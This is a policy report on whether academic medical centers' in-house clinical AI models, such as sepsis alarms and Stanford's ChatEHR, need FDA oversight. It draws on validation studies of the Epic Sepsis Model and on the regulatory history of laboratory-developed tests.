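Both sepsis alarms rely heavily on the structured parts of the record, such as laboratory values. *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, published in 2023, describes NYUTron, a language model that researchers at NYU Langone trained on clinicians' notes. They adapted it to predict readmission within 30 days, death in the hospital, the burden of a patient's other illnesses, length of stay, and whether an insurer would deny a claim.

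NYUTron scored between 78.7% and 94.9%, depending on the task, on a measure where 50% is guessing and 100% is ranking every patient correctly. This beat traditional models by 5 to 15%. The researchers also ran it on live patients, but the trial had no comparison group, so it could show whether the predictions were accurate in practice but not whether anyone got better care. NYUTron is also awkward for a law on clinical AI, because the same underlying model makes predictions that plainly bear on treatment, such as death, and predictions that don't, such as insurance denial.

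Stanford's ChatEHR, which is newer and does far more, loads a patient's record into a large language model so that staff can ask questions about it. The record includes notes, laboratory results, orders and records from other hospitals. Stanford opened the chat tool to about 7,000 physicians and other senior clinicians in September 2025. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) report in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* that 1,075 people trained and became regular users in the first three months. By July 2026 the tool had more than 3,400 active users, according to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*.

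The same platform runs seven "automations", which apply fixed instructions to many records at once. One screens about 600 charts to find the 10 to 40 patients who might be eligible for inpatient hospice care. Others look for infections after surgery, identify patients who could move to a less intensive site, and check billing accounts. Clinicians agreed with 81% of the hospice suggestions they rated, and the hospital referred about a fifth of the patients the clinicians confirmed. These figures cover only patients the software flagged, so they don't show how many eligible patients it missed.

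Users of the chat tool most often ask for a summary. Shah and colleagues checked 719 summaries from the first three months and found an average of 0.73 hallucinations (statements with no basis in the record) and 1.60 inaccuracies (statements that contradict it) per summary. Half of the summaries had at least two such errors. In the pilot, the errors mostly involved the order of events, numerical values, who had done what, and the overall plan of care. The count excludes omissions, although failing to mention a drug allergy could be as dangerous as inventing a procedure.

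Stanford's main safeguard against AI errors is having staff check the answers. Its training video tells them to do this before relying on an answer, but checking takes time, and in June 2025 Stanford was still developing citations to show where in the record a statement came from, according to Stanford Report (2025). Only about 5% of users rate the answers they get, and a third of those ratings are negative.

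The benefits are also uncertain. Stanford estimates that ChatEHR saved $6 million in its first year. It puts the chat tool's savings at $2.2 million a year, assuming each query saves ten minutes of searching. A different Stanford pilot, in which doctors used AI to draft discharge summaries, gives a reason to doubt that estimate. The doctors felt they saved more than ten minutes per summary, but the record system's logs suggested three at most, according to Digital Watch's *Stanford Medicine pilot finds safe use of AI in clinical summaries*. Searching a chart is a different task, but at three minutes a query the chat tool would save roughly $660,000 a year. The doctors in the pilot also reported less burnout, which the logs can't measure, and feedback on 100 of the summaries turned up some omissions (Stanford Report, 2026).

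Stanford hasn't reported a comparison of patients treated with and without ChatEHR. Its best evidence of clinical benefit is anecdotal. In one case, pathologists couldn't identify a patient's cancer after about 70 tissue stains. ChatEHR found an earlier diagnosis from another hospital, which led them to identify it.

### How Duke reviews a model before and after launch

No outside body had to approve these tests, so much depends on the hospitals' own review. Duke has published most of the details of its review process. Its Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight committee, which has three specialized subcommittees, was following 52 algorithms in 2022, according to Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight*. The committee keeps a registry and reviews tools that Duke buys as well as those it builds, according to Duke Health's *AI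 Evaluation & Governance (E&G) Program*.

Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, most of them at Duke, set out the four phases a model goes through:

1. Development: the team builds the model and measures its accuracy on old records.
2. Silent evaluation: the model runs unseen on live data.
3. Effectiveness evaluation: a small group of users tries it, and the team compares its performance and uptake with the existing standard.
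4. General deployment: it goes into wide use, and the team monitors it regularly for drift.

A team has to pass checkpoints along the way. Duke has a faster track for some tools. Duke Health's *Real-World Readiness Checkpoint* (2024), a draft checklist for that track, lists what a team might submit before launch. The list includes results on safety, effectiveness and fairness from live data, a review of a small representative set of patient charts, an analysis of the possible effects of false alarms or hallucinations, and training materials for staff. The team also submits a monitoring plan that has to cover how often to check the model and when to update or retire it. The committee can require approval from a research ethics board before clinical use.

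Under Duke Health's *Sustained Impact Checkpoint* (2024), the team returns after launch with a monitoring report, another chart review and any changes to the plan. It must also document changes that could affect the tool's regulatory status, such as new inputs or a different alert threshold. These records are useful because a small change to a threshold can turn a background score into an urgent alarm.

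In some respects Duke asks for more than the FDA does, because it also checks how a tool works in its own hospitals. But the fast-track checklist describes its contents as "potential supportive evidence" and sets no minimum accuracy or maximum rate of harm. Duke also uses its own reviewers, and they have little research to guide them on fairness. Gadhoumi and colleagues reviewed 35 studies of ways to reduce bias in medical algorithms and found that none had tested its method in actual care.

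Stanford and UC Davis have similar arrangements. Stanford reviews what a tool is for and why, how it will fit into clinical work, and what impact it will have. *An Acceptance Criteria Framework for Determining the Implementation Fit* criticizes this review for not setting a specific performance test that tools must pass. Stanford researchers have also run 12 of their own models silently, and *DEPLOYR* supports this step on the grounds that accuracy on live patients differs from what old records suggest. A UC Davis committee approved 14 of the first 20 models it evaluated, some on condition of a successful pilot, according to UC Davis Health's *Analytics Oversight Committee (AOC)*.

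UW Health's clinical AI committee in Wisconsin does not necessarily oversee AI inside an FDA-approved device if the hospital can't modify the model and its performance is well understood, according to *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*. FDA review can therefore replace some local checking as well as add to it. This matters for Gottlieb's plan because, if Congress moved hospital-built models out of device review, committees like this one would have to do all of the checking.

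### What academic centers use, and what holds them back

Duke and Stanford have unusual resources, but the AAMC's February 2026 letter covers academic health systems more broadly. Its figures are for fiscal year 2024 and are probably out of date. That year, 29% of AAMC members reported having fully integrated AI for clinical support, 25% for predictions about patients, 23% for diagnosis and only 5% for AI-assisted surgery. The figures don't separate tools that hospitals built from tools they bought, so they don't show how many institutions Gottlieb's plan would affect.

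The AAMC emphasized cost. Hospitals have to pay for legal advice, integration with the record system, testing, training and monitoring, and they often can't tell whether the investment pays off. It's also unclear how much insurers will reimburse them. Some centers build their own tools because the market is full of expensive, narrow products that don't work well together. Others do so to keep control of patient data.

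Building Sepsis Watch took about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting work by students and trainees. Duke could reuse the infrastructure, and it started five more machine learning projects in April 2019. A hospital that wants only one model would have a harder time justifying the expense.

The AAMC cited a study in which 91% of models got worse over time as conditions changed, and asked the government to fund research on monitoring. It also suggested that states divide liability among developers, record-system companies and health care providers, as happens in aviation when automation fails.

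The letter does not list FDA review among the barriers. This is some evidence, though not strong, against the idea that device rules are stopping academic centers from building AI. The AAMC was writing to the government's health technology office, not to the FDA, and centers that already consider themselves exempt would have no reason to complain. If cost and liability are the main obstacles, lighter device rules would remove neither, and a new duty to test and monitor models would add to the cost.

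### Where "developed and used in" an academic center ends

NYUTron was clearly built in an academic medical center, since NYU Langone trained the model on its own notes and tested it on its own patients. COMPOSER is harder to classify because its developers used data from Emory University as well as UC San Diego, and newer systems are harder still.

Stanford's ChatEHR relies on companies' general language models to read the patient's chart and write answers. Stanford developed the software that gathers the record, chooses a model for the task and gives it instructions. It pays for the models by the request and can swap one for another. Few centers could avoid relying on companies by building their own models, since industry produced more than 90% of notable AI models in 2025, according to *The New Gravity* (Akbarialiabad, Grada and colleagues, 2026).

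Stanford guards against changes in a company's model by keeping a set of expert-checked answers for each automation and retesting the automation against them after every update. This works less well for the chat tool, because staff can ask it anything, so Stanford checks a sample of its conversations afterwards for errors. A rule requiring proof of accuracy before use would therefore suit the hospice screen much better than the chat tool, even though both run on the same platform.

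Hospitals can also avoid the question by limiting how staff may use a tool. The Dana-Farber Cancer Institute lets staff use its chatbot, GPT4DFCI, for administration, operations and research, but not for direct clinical care. Stanford Medicine Children's Health ran an internal chatbot for more than a year and is now starting to adopt a commercial product, OpenAI for Healthcare, according to 24x7. If staff do the same work with both tools, it would be odd for the law to treat them very differently.

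Tools that centers develop with companies are harder to classify. Athni writes that the center usually supplies patient data with names removed, clinical expertise and a place to test, while the company supplies models, computing and engineers. Houston Methodist worked with Ambience Healthcare on software that drafts notes in emergency departments. Hartford HealthCare and K Health built PatientGPT, which explains laboratory results to patients and flags possible drug interactions. Clinicians can review summaries of those conversations, but the patient may read the answer first, so an argument for light rules that relies on a doctor's judgment doesn't apply well to PatientGPT.

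The partnership between the Mayo Clinic and Microsoft, announced in June 2026, is the clearest test of the proposal. They are developing a health care model with Mayo's data. Mayo will validate it in its own clinics, and Microsoft will then distribute it to other health systems. During validation the model is arguably developed and used in an academic center. Afterwards it is a commercial product, even though the software may not have changed. If the lighter rules covered validation, Congress would have to decide whether evidence gathered under them counts toward FDA review of the commercial product.

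Mayo would also be evaluating a model it helped build. Akbarialiabad and colleagues, one of whom works for Microsoft, argue that independent evaluation is among the main things academic centers can offer now that companies build most of the models. They want centers to keep the right to publish unfavorable results, but a center has less reason to publish them about a model it helped develop.

The last case is a model that an academic medical center extends to a community hospital. Duke extended Sepsis Watch to the emergency departments of its two community hospitals in June 2019, a month before the listed end of the trial at the main hospital. Stanford's rollout of ChatEHR also includes a community hospital. Duke's oversight committee covers Duke Health's hospitals and clinics, so someone is at least responsible for monitoring the model there. But results may differ between sites in the same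 system, as UC San Diego's two emergency departments suggest, so a statute that covered affiliates should still require a test at each site.

Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) have since tested Sepsis Watch at Summa Health, a community system outside Duke, with data on 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments (*Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*). *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a 2026 review, describes the model's performance across health systems as strong and says such results are uncommon. The results are good evidence that the model can recognize sepsis in other hospitals' patients, but they don't show that Summa's nurses would respond as Duke's do, and Duke's committee has no authority over them.

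## The Epic Sepsis Model and whether hospitals can check AI themselves

Lighter rules for hospital-built models would rely on hospitals to find the models' faults. The best-documented evidence on whether they can comes from a commercial product, the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic Systems, a leading seller of hospital record software, released it in 2018. Hundreds of US hospitals had it by June 2021, when the University of Michigan published an outside validation.

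The model does much the same job as the alarms that Duke and UC San Diego built. Every 15 minutes it gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. Epic developed the model with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation.

Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5, or 50%, is no better than guessing. NYUTron's scores are also AUCs.

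### What Michigan found

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) covered 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan's academic medical center between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model's AUC was 0.63, well below the range Epic reported.

The AUC doesn't show what happens on the ward, because that depends on the alert threshold. Michigan used a score of 6, which is within the range Epic suggested. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, list the results at that threshold:

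- Sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases that trigger an alert, was 33%.
- Specificity, the share of patients without sepsis who trigger no alert, was 83%.
- Positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are true, was 12%.

Even with a specificity of 83%, the model raises far more false alerts than correct ones. In 1,000 stays at Michigan, about 66 involve sepsis, of which the model catches 22 and misses 44. It also raises about 159 false alerts among the other 934 stays. Staff therefore have to check 181 patients to find 22 cases, or about eight patients for each case.

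Doctors had already started treating most of those 22 in time. Across the 1,000 stays, the model flagged only about 5 patients with sepsis who hadn't received timely antibiotics. These are the patients an alert is most likely to help, and there was roughly one for every 38 alerts.

Now suppose a hospital with less sepsis installs the same model. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, give sepsis rates for the Mass General Brigham system in Massachusetts. The rate was 2.3% at its community hospitals and 0.9% at its critical access hospitals, a federal category for small, mostly rural hospitals. If sensitivity and specificity stay as they were at Michigan, 1,000 patients look like this:

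| | Michigan (6.6% sepsis) | Community hospital (2.3%) | Critical access hospital (0.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases | 66 | 23 | 9 |
| Caught | 22 | 8 | 3 |
| Missed | 44 | 15 | 6 |
| False alerts | 159 | 167 | 169 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 12% | under 5% | under 2% |

With the same model, staff at the critical access hospital would do nearly as much checking as Michigan's but find 3 cases instead of 22, because there are fewer cases to find.

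In practice, sensitivity and specificity change too. In a study of nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. This may be because sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems. The model's AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across the nine hospitals. It might therefore do better at a small hospital than the table suggests. To find out, the hospital has to test the model on its own patients rather than rely on Michigan's or Epic's results.

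### Why Epic's figures were higher

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, questioned how Epic had defined sepsis but did not accuse the company of getting its analysis wrong. He explained in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, though hospitals and departments bill differently. Epic had also dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians had recognized, at the time they recognized it.

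Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, showed how much the model's measured accuracy depends on when its scores are taken. Across 77,582 Michigan hospital stays, the AUC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, but 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also left out scores from after staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment, it was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

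In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered something before the patient met the criteria. Since the model used antibiotics as an input, it could raise a patient's score because a doctor already suspected an infection. Early scores are also based on less data, which may explain part of the drop. Still, a hospital that buys an early warning system wants to know how well it predicts sepsis before a doctor suspects it, and Epic's figure did not measure that.

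### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022) reports that work began in February 2021, so the Michigan paper can't have prompted the project but may have influenced it. Epic replaced its earlier definition of sepsis with Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition, and replaced a fairly simple statistical formula with a large set of decision trees. It also let hospitals retrain the model on their own records.

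*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained it first. The new version beat the old one at every site. To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science | Emory | MetroHealth |
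|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis rate in the test | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

MetroHealth, a safety-net system in Cleveland, had the least sepsis but a larger share of true alerts than Michigan, because the model was much better at ruling out sepsis at MetroHealth. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases, and nobody would have known without a local test.

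The new version also fixed much of the timing problem. Its AUC fell only slightly when Wong and colleagues counted just the scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. But it can't give reliable scores in the first hour unless a blood count is available, and at Michigan that left 30% of sepsis cases without a usable score before onset. To catch sepsis that begins within 12 hours, staff have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case.

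Mass General Brigham retrained the Epic Sepsis Model on about 250,000 of its own encounters, then ran it on 198,494 others without showing clinicians the results before deciding whether to use it. Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.89 under the Sepsis-3 definition, 0.94 under the definition Medicare uses to judge hospitals' care and 0.85 under a federal surveillance definition. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alerts, the model caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases, but only 11% of its alerts were true. Fewer than half were true even at very high thresholds.

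The method of testing can matter as much as the definition. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new version, without local retraining, on 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine. When they judged each patient by the highest score, as most studies do, the AUC was 0.86, with 6 false alerts for every true one. When they judged the scores hour by hour, based on whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. This second test is closer to what a nurse experiences.

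It's still unclear whether either version saves lives. Dutta and colleagues cite one before-and-after study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in the hospital fell by 44% after an alert based on Epic's model went live. That study identified sepsis through billing codes, and a campaign against sepsis tends to make staff diagnose milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if care doesn't improve.

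### Drift during the pandemic

A model that passes a local test can still go wrong later. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the original model's alerts around the arrival of COVID-19. Between the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, the number of patients fell by 35% but daily alerts rose by 43%. The share of patients triggering an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%.

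Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 because nurses complained of too many. The researchers did not measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been right, since hospitals had canceled routine surgery and the patients who remained were sicker. But hospitals had built their response to the alerts around bacterial sepsis, so even a correct alert could be unhelpful for a patient with COVID-19.

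Local oversight worked fairly well here. The nurses noticed within weeks, and the hospital could switch off the alerts without asking anyone. Slow drift is harder to notice because no single week looks unusual. Dutta and colleagues checked for it week by week and found none, but their study lasted less than six months.

### How many hospitals check their models

Michigan and Mass General Brigham are unusually well equipped for this work. The main evidence on other hospitals is a January 2025 *Health Affairs* study by Nong and colleagues, which used the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey. The University of Minnesota reported that 2,425 hospitals responded to the survey. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias, Healthcare Dive reported.

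Hospitals were more likely to test AI if they had built their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger system. The researchers suggested that others might not test because of the cost, too little technical skill or no financial incentive, or because they underestimate the harm or believe that nobody requires testing (Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*).

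Hospitals reported more testing in the next year's survey. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI. Of those, 82% had evaluated at least some of it for accuracy and 74% for bias. These figures aren't directly comparable with Nong's, which seem to include only hospitals that tested all or most of their models. On that stricter measure, the share testing for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024, and the share testing for bias rose from 44% to 57%. In 2024, 79% also said they monitored or re-evaluated at least some models after putting them into use.

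These numbers may be unreliable because about half of the hospitals didn't respond in 2024, and those that did were describing their own conduct. Fifteen percent of the hospitals using predictive AI said they didn't know whether it had been evaluated for accuracy. A hospital could also answer yes after a quick look at old records, which would be much less thorough than what Mass General Brigham did.

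In the 2024 survey, half of the hospitals using predictive AI said they used some that they had developed themselves. Many of these hospitals belong to large systems that share one model, but they can't all be academic medical centers. A law limited to academic centers, as Gottlieb proposes, would leave many hospital-built models in their present uncertain position.

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, the October 2026 review, found that oversight skills are concentrated in a few institutions. It lists this unequal capacity as one of four gaps in the governance of hospital AI, along with weak monitoring after launch, poor protection against unequal treatment, and unclear accountability. The review is based on 22 studies, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is.

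### Can a hospital judge its own model?

Supporters of lighter rules can cite the Epic case. An academic center found a serious fault in a product that hundreds of hospitals had adopted, and explained the cause. Similar centers then did much of the testing of its replacement. Gottlieb's plan would give such centers more responsibility.

But the Michigan paper came out about three years after the model's release, and many hospitals kept using the model afterwards. Epic told Wong, Currey and colleagues that more than 100 organizations were still using the original version in August 2025. All four health systems in their study, including Michigan, used the original model for live alerts until they switched, and Michigan's data on the new version begin in November 2024. Michigan therefore seems to have still been using the old model more than three years after its own researchers showed that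 it missed two-thirds of cases. It may have had good reasons, since a weak alarm can be better than none. Even so, a law that only required centers to test their models would not have changed this.

The more serious objection is that Michigan was judging someone else's product, while a center that judges its own model has a conflict of interest. It has spent money and thousands of hours of staff time on the model, its researchers want to publish good results, and it may hope to license the model later. The people who would have to report a failure may also be close colleagues of the people who built it.

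The closest evidence on how much this matters comes from Patel and colleagues, who pooled 22 outside studies of Epic's models. For three of the five models with more than one study, the performance range Epic reported was entirely above the outside estimate. The gap was large for the sepsis model (0.76 to 0.83 from Epic, against 0.65 from outside studies) and for a model that predicts death (0.89 against 0.76), but small for one that predicts readmission (0.73 against 0.70). Epic's figure for its deterioration index, which warns that a patient is getting worse, was about right.

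Epic's developers had to choose a definition of sepsis and decide which scores to count, and a hospital's developers have to make the same choices. A team at Tufts could have truthfully reported an AUC of either 0.86 or 0.62 for the same model and the same patients. A team that hopes its model works will find it easy to prefer the higher figure, even without being dishonest.

A hospital does have some advantages over a vendor. It builds the model on the kind of patients it will treat, which avoids one common reason vendors' figures don't hold up elsewhere. Bad alarms also affect the hospital directly, by harming its patients, exhausting its nurses and possibly leading to lawsuits. Nong's finding that hospitals with their own models test more often fits this argument, although those hospitals may simply be richer, and their frequent tests may not be impartial.

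Developers can also assess their own models accurately. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version, and outsiders found 0.82 to 0.92. But Epic produced its figures after outsiders had embarrassed it once, and it could expect them to check again. A hospital that never shares its model doesn't face that pressure.

Outside researchers have studied hospital-built sepsis models much less than Epic's. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that the new Epic model generally performs worse than COMPOSER and Sepsis Watch did in published studies. However, much of the evidence for those two models comes from researchers at UC San Diego and Duke, which built them, so it's hard to know how much of the difference is real.

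Centers could check one another's models at fairly low cost. The four systems in the 2026 study ran the same analysis on their own patients and pooled only the results, so no patient data had to leave any system. A statute that required such a test before a center could rely on the lighter rules would considerably weaken the conflict of interest. Some conflict would remain, because centers collaborate, hire from each other and might go easy on a model if they expect the center that built it to review theirs next.

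Many poorer hospitals can't test a model at all. Duke and Stanford have already extended their models to community hospitals, so Gottlieb's supporters can't dismiss this problem by replying that his plan covers only academic centers.

Hiring a data scientist would not fully solve the problem either. Epic recommends retraining its new model on at least 35,000 encounters. Mass General Brigham's two critical access hospitals had 11,215 encounters between them in five and a half months, so at that rate each would need almost three years to collect enough. They had 102 sepsis cases in that period, or about 51 each. If a model caught 60% of 51 cases, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 73%, so a hospital couldn't tell whether the alarm was useful or poor.

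A large system can get around this by retraining and testing the model centrally, as Mass General Brigham did, and then looking at the results from its small hospitals as a group. Independent hospitals can't do this, but most haven't faced the problem yet because only 37% of them used predictive AI in 2024, compared with 86% of hospitals in larger systems.

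## How Washington regulated tests that laboratories make in-house

Hospitals made their own diagnostic tests long before they built AI models. These laboratory-developed tests examine blood, tissue or other specimens, and the Congressional Research Service gives genomic tests for cancer and most newborn screening as examples. As with a hospital-built AI model, the institution that makes the test also uses it on patients. For decades, the FDA claimed authority over these tests but mostly chose not to use that authority.

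Gottlieb and Mark McClellan, another former FDA commissioner, supported the VALID Act, a bill on diagnostic tests, in a 2022 JAMA op-ed. In 2024 Gottlieb suggested borrowing from the bill for medical AI. RAPS's summary of his 2026 proposal doesn't mention laboratory tests, so he may not be relying on the comparison now, but the regulation of those tests is the closest American precedent for what he wants.

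### What the 1988 law checks

The main federal law on laboratories is the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, or CLIA. Congress passed it in response to negligent laboratories, and one of its main aims was to reduce missed diagnoses on Pap tests, according to Sundling (2026), in *Urgent action needed for safe laboratory testing*. Any facility that examines human specimens to help diagnose or treat people needs a federal certificate. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) sets standards for staff, quality control and record-keeping, and inspectors normally visit every two years. Many laboratories must also take part in proficiency testing, in which an outside organization sends them all the same samples and grades their results.

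A laboratory that makes its own test has to show that the test has analytical validity, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure, accurately and consistently. A test has clinical validity if its results reflect something true about the patient's health. A laboratory could measure a blood protein perfectly and still mislead patients if the protein had nothing to do with the cancer the test was meant to detect. CMS checks analytical validity but not clinical validity, and usually does so at an inspection after the test is in use.

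That omission would be more serious for AI. Once a hospital has confirmed that a sepsis model receives the right data, little about its analytical validity is left to check, because the computer will do the arithmetic correctly. The original Epic Sepsis Model calculated its score as designed, but the score was bad at finding sepsis. Weissman and Herman, the Penn researchers, want oversight of hospital AI to resemble the laboratory law. A close copy of that law would cover the hospital's staff and records but miss this kind of failure.

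### Why the FDA wanted to step in

The FDA held that the 1976 law on medical devices gave it authority over laboratories' own tests. It chose not to enforce its requirements for most of them, reasoning that they were fairly simple and that local specialists made them in small numbers. Over time the tests became more complex, and some laboratories began testing specimens from across the country. In 2014 the FDA proposed phasing in oversight, but it shelved the plan after the 2016 election.

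In 2015 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published 20 case studies of tests that it said had harmed patients or could have. One was a blood test for ovarian cancer whose false positives could have led healthy women to have their ovaries removed. During the pandemic, the FDA found design or validation problems in 82 of the first 125 requests from laboratories to authorize COVID-19 tests.

Academic medical centers have had failures too. In 2006 Dartmouth-Hitchcock Medical Center in New Hampshire thought it had an outbreak of whooping cough. It tested nearly 1,000 staff with a rapid molecular test and told 142 people that they seemed to have the disease. Thousands received antibiotics or a vaccine, but cultures confirmed no cases.

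A case at Duke is closer to hospital-built AI. From 2007, Duke researchers ran trials that used formulas based on gene activity to choose patients' chemotherapy. Two outside statisticians, Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, could not reproduce the results. Duke suspended the trials in 2009, restarted them in early 2010 after commissioning a review, and ended them later that year. Federal investigators later found that one of the researchers, Anil Potti, had used false data. Duke's current committee for clinical algorithms asks for much more evidence, including results on live data, but the 2010 restart shows that an academic center can have every reason to be careful and still approve a faulty formula of its own.

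This evidence doesn't show how often laboratories' tests fail. Twenty case studies are few compared with the roughly 80,000 such tests the FDA later estimated were on the market. The COVID-19 figure is a rate, but it comes from an emergency in which laboratories were hurrying and had few patient samples.

The laboratories answer that their tests perform well and that FDA review would slow them down. In its letter to CMS, the Association for Molecular Pathology (2026), whose members include many academic laboratory scientists, points to more than a decade of excellent results in proficiency testing. One study it cites compared laboratories' own tests for three cancer genes with FDA-approved ones, and both were over 97% accurate. This is good evidence of analytical validity, but it can't settle the argument about clinical validity, because proficiency testing only checks whether a laboratory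 found the mutation and doesn't show whether the mutation is clinically meaningful.

The laboratories' argument about speed is stronger. In early 2020 the University of Washington's virology laboratory had its own coronavirus test while the government's test was malfunctioning. The laboratory had to seek FDA authorization under the emergency rules, which the agency did not relax until February 29. Laboratories also worry about cost. A hospital may run dozens of tests that few patients need, and in 2024 the standard FDA fee for a premarket approval application was nearly half a million dollars.

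### The 2024 rule and the Texas ruling

On May 6, 2024, the FDA tried to settle the matter by regulation. It added the words "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory" to its definition of diagnostic products (FDA's *Laboratory Developed Tests*). It planned to phase out its enforcement discretion over four years, first requiring laboratories to report harmful errors and finally requiring premarket review. Tests already on the market would have been exempt from premarket review.

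The FDA had asked for comments on whether to treat academic medical centers differently, and decided not to. Pink Sheet's *It's Official* reported that the rule had no special exemption for them, only a general one for tests that address "unmet needs". That exemption applied when a laboratory belonged to a health system, tested that system's own patients and had no suitable FDA-authorized test to use instead. The agency therefore thought that making a test for one's own patients could justify lighter rules, but only if the patients had no good alternative. Under the same principle, a hospital could not get lighter rules for its own sepsis alarm if a suitable authorized product existed.

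Laboratory groups sued, and on March 31, 2025, Judge Sean Jordan of the federal district court for the Eastern District of Texas struck down the whole rule in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*. The decision had "sweeping implications" for laboratories and patients, according to Papagiannopoulos. Jordan did not defer to the FDA's reading of its own powers, because the Supreme Court had ended that kind of deference in 2024. The Act defines a device by listing things such as instruments, machines and implants, which he took to mean physical products. He considered a laboratory test to be a service that professionals perform using such products. He also reasoned that Congress had created a separate system for laboratories in CLIA and put a different agency in charge of it.

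A hospital could make the same argument for its sepsis alarm, since software isn't a physical object and the hospital uses it to provide care, but the argument would be weak on its own.

In 2016 Congress listed kinds of software that are not devices, which would have been pointless if no software could be a device. The alarm also scores every patient automatically, without a professional doing anything. Hospital AI has no equivalent of CLIA, and the ruling doesn't bind other courts.

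According to AABB's *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025), the FDA declined to appeal and restored the old wording on September 19, 2025. No appeals court has therefore reviewed Jordan's reasoning.

### Where things stand in late 2026

Laboratory-developed tests are again regulated under CLIA alone, but even the Association for Molecular Pathology, one of the winning plaintiffs, has asked CMS to strengthen CLIA by explicitly requiring laboratories to establish the clinical validity of their tests. The association would accept many kinds of evidence, including published studies and case histories. That standard would be too lenient for AI, because a model's results at one hospital are a poor guide to its results at another, as was true of Epic's model.

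In May 2026 Representative Neal Dunn, a Florida physician, introduced the *Enhancing Clinical Laboratory Innovation and Access Act of 2026*, which offers one way to regulate in-house products without calling them devices. It would write the Texas ruling into law but also set a standard of analytical and clinical validity, create a central database of tests and make laboratories report errors, according to Covington's *Enhancing Clinical Laboratory Innovation and Access Act* (2026).

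CMS may also change its regulations. In July 2026, CMS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked how laboratories use AI to interpret results and how they verify that it works. They also asked about "data-only" facilities, which analyze results without handling specimens. CLIA is generally thought not to cover such facilities, according to Epstein Becker Green's *CMS Seeks Broad Stakeholder Input on CLIA Regulations* (2026). If CMS extended CLIA to them, some clinical AI could come under laboratory law without a new statute, though a model that mostly uses vital signs and notes would still be a poor fit. Comments closed on September 14. Sundling, citing a pathologists' society, expects the next proposal to loosen the rules.

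### The VALID Act

The VALID Act was the most detailed attempt at a compromise. Its forerunner was a 2017 discussion draft, and members of Congress introduced versions of the bill in 2020 and 2021, according to AgencyIQ's *What's Next for Diagnostics Reform in the US*. The version that returned to the U.S. Congress in 2023, the *VALID Act of 2023*, would have taken diagnostic tests out of the device category and created a new one, "in vitro clinical tests", for commercial kits and laboratories' own tests alike. The FDA would have regulated both. Tests would have needed a "reasonable assurance" of analytical and clinical validity, and the amount of review would have depended on what could happen if nobody noticed a wrong result:

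| Risk | Effect of an unnoticed wrong result | Review |
|---|---|---|
| High | Likely to cause serious harm or death, or to delay life-sustaining treatment, and safeguards can't reduce the risk enough | Full premarket review, with a decision due in 90 days |
| Moderate | Anything in between, including tests that would be high-risk without safeguards | Shorter premarket review, with a decision due in 60 days, or technology certification |
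| Low | Minimal or quickly reversible harm, and only a remote risk to patients | None before use, but the developer keeps evidence on file |

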